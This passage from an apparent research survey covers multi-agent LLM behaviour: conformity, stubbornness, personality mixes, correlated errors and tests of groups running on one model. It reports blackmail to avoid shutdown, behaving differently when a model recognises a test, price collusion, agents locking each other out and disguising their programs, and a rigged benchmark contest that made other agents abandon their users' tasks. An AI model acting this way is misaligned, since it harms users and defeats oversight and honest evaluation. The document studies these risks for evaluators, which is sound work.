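A partner's words also enter the agent's context, and may affect it as an instruction would. In a 2024 experiment, Ivar Frisch and Mario Giulianelli gave GPT-3.5 agents either a creative or an analytical persona and had them write stories together. The creative agents gave more consistent answers to a Big Five questionnaire than the analytical ones, so the effect of company depended on the persona. GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, and later work has looked at what agents do as well as how they describe themselves.

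*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied whether an agent keeps making the same choice within a repeated game. Cheap talk is a message that doesn't bind the sender or directly affect payoffs. The researchers tested four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in four kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of agents played 19,200 games of ten rounds each. In half the conditions, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every choice.

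Without messages, agents switched from one option to the other on 63.8% of possible occasions, compared with 18.9% with messages. Messages reduced switching in all four games, and also led agents to settle more often on the option that had a high payoff when both chose it. But the effect varied across the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Messages made choices significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five, all of which involved games presented as social or team situations.

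A switching rate of 63.8% may sound like random play, but it is too high for that. If an agent chooses option A with probability p in each round, independently of what it did before, the chance that it switches between two rounds is

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 switched 94.4% of the time without messages. In most of its games it alternated strictly between the two options, even in a game where one of them always paid more whatever the partner did. A score for average cooperation would put this agent at 50%, the same as an agent that flipped a coin. Yet after a single round, an observer could predict all its remaining choices.

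This alternation follows a regular pattern, but it may not reveal anything about how the model cooperates. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating the last option they wrote. Presenting the earlier rounds differently could test this. Some of the steadying effect also depended little on what the partner said. When the researchers replayed recorded games with Qwen, the partner's latest message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. Larger models may behave quite differently, so the study is more useful for deciding what evaluators should measure than for predicting how today's leading agents play.

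### Following the majority

In August 2026, several news reports described a thousand AI agents agreeing without anyone telling them to. The research first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). *Science Advances* published it in 2026 under a slightly different title, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

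Each agent in a group started with one of two arbitrary opinions. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The prompt didn't ask for agreement, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. To describe the state of the group, the researchers used

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents holding each opinion and N is their total. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion approximately followed

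P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to +1, and β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the model chooses at random. With m = 0.2, a model picks the majority's opinion about 60% of the time if β = 1 and about 77% of the time if β = 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception because it sometimes went against small majorities.

Let m be the group's average opinion, with the two opinions counted as +1 and −1. When m is small, the average opinion of the agents that choose next is about βm. If β is above 1, these agents lean further towards the majority than the group does, so a small majority tends to grow, and if β is below 1 it tends to shrink. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

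For most models, however, β fell as the group grew, and beyond a certain size full agreement became extremely unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority strongly in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. These are all models from 2023 and 2024. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, also notes that the choice had no right answer, reward or practical consequence. Copying others is a reasonable way to choose between meaningless labels, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would abandon a view it had reason to hold.

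A follow-up replaced the labels with 100 pairs of real positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models and added a second number, h, for a model's own preference:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

A positive h favours the first position. When m = −h, the preference and the majority cancel, and the model is equally likely to choose either position. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured renewable energy so strongly that groups of its agents always returned to that position, even from a large majority for fossil fuels. On whether gender should depend on self-identification or biological sex, evenly divided groups of Gemma agents settled on self-identification. When about 90% of the agents started out favouring biological sex, nearly all the groups settled on biological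 sex. For the same two positions, the outcome in groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents didn't depend on the starting split in this way.

Gemma still had its preference on the second question, since the preference returned whenever the group was evenly divided. An evaluator who questioned a single agent would have measured it correctly but not learned how large a majority was needed to override it. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that follow-up work suggests models also conform to incorrect answers.

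### An if-then profile

An agent that changes its behaviour can be as predictable as one that doesn't, if the evaluator knows the conditions. Suppose the company asks several agents whether a risky deletion should go ahead, and each can see the others' answers. Two of the agents follow the formula with preference, treating "decline" as the first position. Agent X has β = 2 and h = 0.6, and agent Y has β = 0.5 and h = 2.4.

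| If this share of the other agents declines | X declines | Y declines |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 92% | 92% |
| 20% | 50% | 86% |
| None | 17% | 80% |

The two agents appear equally cautious when opinion in the group is evenly divided. X is slightly more careful than Y in a group that tends to decline deletions, but it would be a much worse choice for a group that tends to approve them. X declines about 65% of the time on average across the table's four rows, but that average is a poor prediction for any single row.

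Unlike Walter Mischel's profiles of children, a formula can also predict behavior in situations that fall between the tested ones. If 35% of the other agents decline, X should decline about 77% of the time. The company would need to check this prediction before relying on the formula, because the conformity experiments asked agents for opinions and did not involve deleting anything. It could do so with a few dozen runs. A close match would support the profile, while a large miss would mean that something else also affects X, such as which agents are in the majority or what reasons they give.

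Repeating the runs also helps us tell the three kinds of change apart. If X declines 50% of requests in the third row today and 48% tomorrow, the difference is probably noise. The drop from 92% in the second row to 50% in the third is lawful. If after a hundred turns the two agents declined requests at the same rate as each other in every row, the trait that distinguished them would be gone, at least for conversations of that length.

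### Being tested

A test is itself a setting, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

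Recognising a test affects a trait score only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models working as email agents in a fictional company could blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which belief the model stated, so a model already inclined to blackmail in a given run might have been more likely to treat the situation as real. In a more direct experiment, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some scenarios.

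The effect on a trait score depends on how often the agent takes a request for a test. If it does so with probability q, declines a proportion a of those requests and declines a proportion b of the others, then

overall rate of declining = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose the billing agent recognises 80% of the company's test requests as tests, and declines 99% of those and 79% of the rest. Its test score is then 95%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will decline 80% of risky deletions in actual use. The other 20% will go through, which is four times the 5% expected from its test score.

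Evaluation awareness can also make the less safe agent score higher. A rival that declines 85% of requests whether or not it recognises a test would score ten points lower than the billing agent but be safer in use. Running more test requests of the same kind would only make the misleading scores more precise. The company would learn more by copying the wording and surrounding files of real requests and running both agents on them with deletion secretly disabled. It could then compare the results with logs from actual work.

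## How does a mix of traits affect a group of agents?

The company can learn how each of its agents behaves from logs of their actual work, but some jobs take several agents. One might draft a refund, another check it against the customer's records, and a third negotiate with an agent that represents the customer. A group like this can do badly even if each agent does well when tested alone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers agree to keep prices high.

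Agents can fail to coordinate when they are stubborn, and also when two of them keep abandoning their own plans for each other's. Aggression and vengefulness make conflict more likely. Trusting and cooperative agents may collude, so a trait that prevents one failure can cause another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's games, and it also fixed prices with other sellers in a simulated business.

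Agents can also fail as a group when none of them has a trait that looks like a fault. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Testing each model only with others trained on the same rules would not have revealed the problem.

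### How one stubborn agent can move a group

Suppose three agents each rate how safe a deletion is, from 0 to 1. One starts at 1 and the other two at 0. In every round, each agent replaces its rating with the average of all three. After one round, all three ratings are 1/3, and they no longer change.

Now suppose the first agent never moves. If x is the rating the other two share, then

x(next) = (1 + 2x) / 3.

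The other two agents start at 0 and move to 1/3, then 5/9, then 19/27. Their distance from 1 shrinks by a third in every round, so after t rounds they are at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 0.98 after ten rounds. The stubborn agent pulls the others toward its view even though they outnumber it two to one. The formula is the same whether the stubborn agent is the only one that noticed a working backup or has misread the log.

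A larger group resists a stubborn agent for longer but eventually gives way. With ten agents, the distance between the stubborn agent and the other nine shrinks by a tenth each round, so the nine need seven rounds to get past the halfway point, compared with two rounds in the group of three. If two agents in a group of three are stubborn and start at opposite ends, they deadlock and the third agent is stuck at 1/2.

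Even a slight attachment to their first opinions greatly changes where agents settle. If the two flexible agents give 10% of the weight in every round to their original rating of 0, they settle at 0.75 instead of 1. If they give it 25%, they settle at 0.5. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) found that a formula of this type closely matches how groups of language models change their opinions.

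### Stubbornness in different networks

In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents random numbers from 0 to 100 and asked them to agree on one. The prompt didn't suggest a method, and the agents mostly chose to average. Over 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number was usually close to the average of the starting numbers, and it varied less in larger groups.

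The researchers then told some agents to be stubborn and others to be suggestible. A suggestible agent gradually moved to a stubborn partner's number. Two stubborn agents rarely agreed, and two suggestible ones could keep swapping numbers indefinitely. Groups of ten suggestible agents often agreed, though, because each agent moved to where most of the others were. Groups of ten with several stubborn members could split into two camps. Chen and colleagues illustrate these patterns with example runs and don't say how often each occurred.

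The network had similar effects. When agents 2 and 3 could see agent 1's number but agent 1 couldn't see theirs, they moved to its number. Agent 1 had no information that could lead it to change its number, and it hadn't been instructed to be stubborn. An observer who saw only the numbers could easily mistake the effect of agent 1's place in the network for a trait.

More recent work measures stubbornness without assigning it to agents. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) placed 36 agents in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent would earn £0.20 if the group agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if it agreed on the other, and nothing without unanimous agreement. Usually half the agents preferred each colour. Across six open models, agents agreed in only 7.6% of 2,160 games. GPT-5.6 Sol agents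 agreed in 72% of 180 games, though under a different selection of conditions.

Jones and colleagues counted a move as stubborn when an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Games with more stubborn moves were less likely to end in agreement (correlation −0.44). Part of this correlation comes from how stubborn moves are defined, because agents in a group close to agreement have few chances to oppose their neighbours. GPT-5.6 Sol made the fewest stubborn moves.

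But flexibility didn't help in every network. One network had nine clusters of four agents, each joined to the next by a single link. If every cluster is unanimous but some are red and others blue, no agent is in a minority among its neighbours, so agents that follow their neighbours will never change. An occasional stubborn move can break this kind of deadlock. Without messages, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games on this network. When agents could message their neighbours, it succeeded in 18 of 30, partly because the agents passed on news about other clusters. On the other two networks it played, it succeeded in at least 23 of 30 games in every condition.

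A well-connected minority didn't lead the group either. When the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue, the open models reached agreement in 26 of 180 games, always on the majority's colour. In comparable experiments with people, well-connected minorities often win. The result probably differs from that of the one-way network because these agents could see their neighbours and give way.

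### Disagreeable teams

Agents in a team need to get their work done as well as agree. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) at Arizona State University tested how personality affects teams of three agents writing computer games, teams of five developing research ideas, and pairs bargaining over consumer products. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and, in the main experiment, had the same personality prompt. The disagreeable version began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish".

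The table shows the change from ordinary teams to disagreeable ones. Milestones are steps towards finishing a task, as judged by a language model. Cohen's d, in brackets, is the size of the change in standard deviations.

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 to 12.4 (0.06) | 10.5 to 10.8 (0.06) | 31% to 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 to 9.5 (0.51) | 10.5 to 3.5 (1.41) | 37% to 1% |
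| Grok-3 | 14.4 to 10.9 (1.69) | 17.0 to 11.8 (1.30) | 0% to 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 to 8.8 (0.43) | 9.7 to 5.8 (0.78) | 18% to 0% |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that disagreeableness badly damages bargaining and open-ended research but has little effect on coding. They attribute the difference to the strict rules that code has to satisfy, however rudely the agents talk to one another. One disagreeable Claude agent called a teammate an "incompetent fool", but Claude's teams still completed as many milestones as before.

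The evidence for bargaining is strong, but the evidence for a difference between coding and research is weaker. The difference is large for GPT-4o, which lost 13% of its milestones in coding and 66% in research. Grok-3 lost 24% in coding and 30% in research, but its coding loss was larger when measured in standard deviations. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek, the coding results are too imprecise to rule out losses of more than 1.3 standard deviations. The research teams also had two more members, so team size could explain some of the difference. The paper reports that code quality didn't fall, but ordinary teams averaged only 1.0 to 1.7 on a 1-to-5 scale, so there was hardly any room for it to fall.

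Part of the damage came from the hostile wording. A milder prompt described the agents as direct, candid and "skeptical of consensus". With it, GPT-4o's research teams reached 8.9 milestones, compared with 3.5 under the hostile prompt and 10.5 ordinarily. Grok-3 and DeepSeek hardly improved. Agreement in bargaining was still lower than usual, at 16% for GPT-4o, 10% for Claude and 7% for DeepSeek. But the milder prompt also leaves out selfishness, so it may describe a different trait rather than the same one in politer words.

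To test whether the disagreeable bargainers were only obeying an instruction to be uncooperative, Keluskar and colleagues told other agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the usual 95%, while agents told never to accept did so in 63%. The disagreeable agents therefore bargained fairly normally until the moment of acceptance.

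Agreeable pairs settled more often (71% for GPT-4o, 60% for Claude and 26% for DeepSeek) and after fewer rounds. The study doesn't report the prices they accepted, so we can't tell whether they settled too early. In research and coding, extra agreeableness made no significant difference, possibly because developers already train these models to be agreeable.

If ordinary teams did agree too early, adding one critic should help. In a pilot, the researchers put a single disagreeable agent in the first, second or third position of an ordinary team. Across three models, two kinds of task and three positions, all 18 averages in their table are below the ordinary team's, although they write that a critic in first position can match or slightly exceed an ordinary team. The critic's position also affected performance. GPT-4o's research teams reached 9.7 milestones with the critic first and 4.2 with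 the critic second. In coding, Grok-3 did worse with one critic in second position (7.1) than with a whole team of disagreeable agents (10.9). A company that wants a critic on its team should therefore test the exact arrangement it plans to use.

### Agreement without accuracy

Milder differences between agents can change how a group talks without changing its results. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had agents label transcripts of mathematics tutoring (qualitative coding). Two agents, each bold, empathetic or balanced, decided which of eight labels, such as "greeting" or "encouragement", applied to each of 579 remarks, and discussed any disagreements. If they still couldn't agree, a third, neutral agent decided.

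In four of six open models, pairs with different personas were less likely to agree immediately and more likely to agree after discussion. The mix had no significant effect on how often pairs failed to agree, or on how often their final labels matched those of human experts. Groups were also no better than single agents. Over more than 77,000 decisions, DeepSeek R1 matched the experts 90.0% of the time as a group and 89.9% alone, while the smallest Llama model fell from 85.5% alone to 81.6% as a group. In 432 detailed comparisons, the single agent did significantly better in 65 and the group did significantly better in five.

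However, the measure of accuracy isn't very sensitive. Most labels are rare, so a program that applied no labels would match the experts about 92% of the time, going by the frequencies in the paper. An improvement in spotting the rare labels could therefore be hard to see.

Even so, it makes sense that personas mattered less here than in bargaining. Both agents saw the same remark and definitions, so neither depended on the other for information, and the third agent could end a deadlock. Borchers and colleagues cite the experiments with stubborn and suggestible agents as evidence that mixed groups perform better, but those experiments had no correct answer, so they show only that a stubborn agent and a suggestible one can agree more easily than two stubborn agents or two suggestible ones.

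### Personality and memory

Each pair in the bargaining study negotiated a single sale, but agents that meet repeatedly can also react to what happened before. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) studied this with 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They were placed in a "social particle swarm", a simulation where agents move around a plane and distance represents the closeness of their relationships. At each of 500 steps, every agent played the prisoner's dilemma with those near it, then could move towards or away from them. When both players cooperated, they earned more if they were closer together.

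Each agent received random Big Five scores, mostly near the human average, and a record of its last zero to three encounters with each neighbour. A second version left the personality scores out of the prompt.

| Encounters remembered | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Assigning personalities lowered cooperation by only 6 percentage points when agents had no memory, but by 57 points when they remembered one encounter. Agents with a long memory also scattered across the plane, which was sensible because two defectors each lost points and an isolated agent lost nothing.

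Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few agents inclined to defect, such as those with low agreeableness, cause distrust to spread, and that memory then sustains it. Individual behaviour fits this account. When agents remembered one encounter, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.55 and neuroticism at −0.23. But the comparison doesn't prove that the mix of personalities caused the collapse. Telling agents that they have average human agreeableness may make them less cooperative than Gemini normally is, even if they all get the same score. Giving all 100 agents identical average scores would distinguish between the two explanations.

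### When successful strategies spread

A group's composition can also change, because people copy agents that do well and drop those that don't. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They turned the strategies into programs, which played 1,000-round matches. The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones.

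To simulate selection, the researchers had every member of a population play every other member. They then copied one member, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and used the copy to replace a member picked at random. They repeated this until only one attitude was left.

With GPT-4o's basic strategies, two cooperative players earned 3.00 points each per round and two aggressive players earned 1.81 each. When one of each met, the aggressive player earned 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. Aggression wins the individual match but may not spread through a group. In a group of 12 with one aggressive player, that player would average 2.09, while the 11 cooperative players would average about 2.87 because they mostly play one another. Aggressive players average more than cooperative ones only if there are at least nine of them, so aggression can die out or take over depending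 on how common it is at the start.

The result also depends on how a model develops its strategy. When GPT-4o criticised and revised its strategies, the cooperative ones earned more than the aggressive ones against every kind of opponent, so cooperation had the advantage in any mix.

Later studies report different results for larger groups and newer models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026) tested three leading models in games about shared resources and common funds, and found that selfish strategies took over in larger groups and left everyone worse off. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that newer models still favour cooperation in populations of 12, and notes the apparent tension with that result. Differences between the games may explain some of the disagreement, because a cooperator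 can punish a defector directly in a two-player match, while withholding a contribution from a large common fund punishes everyone. Each contributor to a large fund also gets back very little of what it puts in.

### Are prompted traits only acted parts?

Most of these experiments create traits by prompting, and sometimes the prompt nearly determines the result. *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking* (Li, 2024) reports that Chen and colleagues told their stubborn agents to "prefer to remain stationary" and then measured whether they moved. This shows what a group does if one member stays put, but not whether a model that is stubborn in other ways would stay put.

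The objection matters less to a company that uses prompts to give its own agents their roles, as the researchers did, than to someone who wants to mix models from different developers and knows only how each behaves by default. A trained trait may last longer than a prompted one, which can fade in a long conversation, and it may be subtler than "very unkind, very uncooperative".

None of these studies directly compares a prompted trait with the same trait produced by training. The swarm experiment comes closest, because Gemini's own tendency to cooperate held up much better than cooperation among agents with assigned personalities. Unprompted differences can also affect groups. The drivers that Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned failed together without any personality prompt, and Jones and colleagues found large unprompted differences in stubbornness between models. Prompted and trained traits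 may work alike, since system prompts and fine-tuning can move a model along the same persona vectors. A direct test would prompt one set of agents and train another until both scored the same for stubbornness when tested alone, then compare how groups of each kind behave.

### When composition matters

The mix of traits matters most when agents can't succeed without one another. For example, a sale needs both sides to accept, and disagreeable agents prevented almost all sales. When two agents labeled the same text, each could do the job alone, and the choice of personas made no detectable difference to accuracy.

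The mix of traits also matters more when nothing outside the group corrects its mistakes. A neutral judge can end a deadlock, and failed software tests give even a hostile team a definite problem to fix. The group in the averaging example had no such check, so one stubborn agent could lead it to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

Small differences between agents can grow when they interact repeatedly. Personalities had little effect in the swarm until agents could remember what their neighbours had done. The swarm's agents could also move away from bad partners, which agents in most teams can't do. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) points out that in earlier studies of personality in agent teams, the experimenter always decided who worked with whom. If agents could choose their partners, a disagreeable one might do less damage because the others would avoid it.

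No experiment here varies all three conditions at once, so their relative importance is unknown, but they are still a reasonable guide to when group testing is worthwhile. A company can test ten billing agents one at a time if each serves its own customers and they never communicate. If three billing agents remember past disputes, answer to nobody else and have to agree on every large deletion, the company should test them together, in the order in which they will speak.

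## What happens when all the agents run on one model?

The three billing agents that have to agree on every large deletion may all run on the same model, which is convenient because the company has only one model to test and pay for. A single-model group has no mix of traits unless prompts or memories create one, so it avoids some of the clashes between stubborn and flexible agents. Its main weakness is that the agents tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

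### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose 100 agents face the same decision and each has a 5% chance of choosing badly. On average, five choose badly, however similar the agents are. If they err independently, the chance that 20 or more choose badly is about one in ten million. If their choices are fully correlated, there is a 5% chance that all 100 choose badly and a 95% chance that none do.

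Let p be the chance that one agent chooses badly, n the number of agents and c the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the share that chooses badly is

p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)c].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the group grows, but the second approaches c. The table gives the standard deviation of the share for p = 5%, in percentage points.

| Correlation between agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
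|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Even at a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 agents to 1,000 makes almost no difference.

Copies of a model can make correlated errors without communicating. Given the same context, they have the same probability of each response, although the software draws each response separately. Suppose the model handles 90% of cases perfectly but chooses badly half the time in the other 10%. Its overall error rate is 5%, and the correlation between copies that face the same case is 0.47. In a group of 100 agents, about 50 fail together in one case out of ten. The chance of 20 or more bad choices is therefore about 10%. If the errors were fully correlated, that chance would be 5%, but all 100 agents would fail each time.

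Testing one agent on a random sample of cases would reveal the 5% error rate but not how correlated the errors are across copies. To measure that, the company would have to give several copies the same cases and check whether they get the same ones wrong.

### How strongly copies' errors are correlated

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked copies of each of 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.51 million answers before the agents communicated, and measured each error in powers of ten. Two copies' errors typically had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, because all the copies tended to overestimate or underestimate on the same questions. Within a single question, the copies' deviations from their average were almost uncorrelated.

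Averaging the copies' answers removes their individual deviations but not the error they share. Using a team of 30 copies instead of a single agent reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' answers had been equally likely to fall above or below the right answer, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

A formula from survey statistics, which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies to teams of language models, converts correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

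effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With c = 0.906, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Discussion doesn't help much either. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers among Fortuna and Bertalanič's agents by 93% but hardly changed their shared error, so a user who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a lower but still substantial correlation when agents bet on which of two answers was true. The correlation between copies of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Groups of 5 to 40 agents all had an effective number below 1.5. Training on preferred responses raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70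 billion.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common falsehoods, so copies of a model may make the same mistakes more often than they would on ordinary questions. Both studies also used fairly small models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning, so the exact correlations may not apply to today's leading agents.

Shared evidence adds to the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a limit on what agents can learn from a common source. If σ² is the variance of the error they all inherit from the source, ν² the variance of each agent's own error in reading it, and γ the correlation between those reading errors, then no number of agents can reduce the variance of their average below

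σ² + γν².

For example, with σ² = 1, ν² = 4 and γ = 0.5, one agent has a variance of 5 and infinitely many have a variance of 3. If the customer's records are wrong, ten billing agents that read them will all be wrong, even if each reads them perfectly.

### Copies that make the same choice

Shared tendencies can also cause trouble when no single choice is wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group had to make something impressive, over half of the agents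 built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, although they could have discussed their plans.

A duplicate name is easy to fix, but the same habit can exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Asking more often makes sense for one agent if the others don't, but all the copies did it.

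In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't report how many games ended this way or in which round the agents defected. If they defected near the end, they may have been responding to a known final round, as Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do in Affonso's games.

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods that each bought at the same wholesale price, with the goal of maximising its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until almost no profit remains. Agents with a private channel began to discuss avoiding a price war in the first round and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third. Agents with no direct communication still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

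Anthropic calls both results collusion. The agreement on minimum prices clearly is, but matching prices are weaker evidence, since competition between identical sellers also produces equal prices. To distinguish collusion from competition, we would need to know whether prices stayed well above the wholesale cost, and Anthropic gives no figures for that. It also doesn't compare these groups with groups of mixed models, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from running copies of one model.

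### Copies that divide the work

Copies of a model can act differently once they have different histories and a way to share them. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, and a forum where they could coordinate. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (short pieces of text). Agents working independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 while generating 6.5 million.

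The comparison favors the group, because about half of the flaws it found were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within the code assigned to the independent agents, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both was better than using either alone.

Building a game is harder to divide among agents than finding flaws, where one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents write a fantasy game over 12 hours, and compared five Claude models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on one another's files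 and still got most changes accepted. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

### Whom a copy trusts

Two further experiments tested how agents weigh information from others. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent's instructions didn't mention this. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

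The second experiment used a hidden-profile task, in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, and a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. When groups chose wrongly, the agents had either failed to mention their private facts or given way to the apparent consensus.

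Making the agents more sceptical would help against the lying scout but could make the hidden profile harder to solve, because the others can't easily tell a lone agent with a decisive fact from one with a false claim. In a single-model group, all the members are also likely to be about equally sceptical, so if one copy ignores the dissenter, the others probably will too.

### Three copies with incompatible orders

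In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting jobs. Each had to translate the same Python program into a different language and put its version into service. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They cut off one another's access, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

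- **Truce:** all three agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter. This was the outcome in 98% of runs with Mythos 5.
- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached a settlement within two hours. A company that updates its model should therefore repeat its group tests as well as its single-agent tests.

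Anthropic rejects the conclusion that more capable models are simply more prosocial, meaning readier to settle conflicts in ways the other agents can accept. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and in some runs they later reversed the lockout. The 98% figure is based only on how runs ended, so it includes runs in which an agent first did real damage. A more capable agent can also do that damage faster.

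A truce may not be what the users wanted, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent using the Rust language looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the jobs their users had assigned. In other successful runs, the agents removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide, which is probably what most operators would prefer.

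### Societies built on one model

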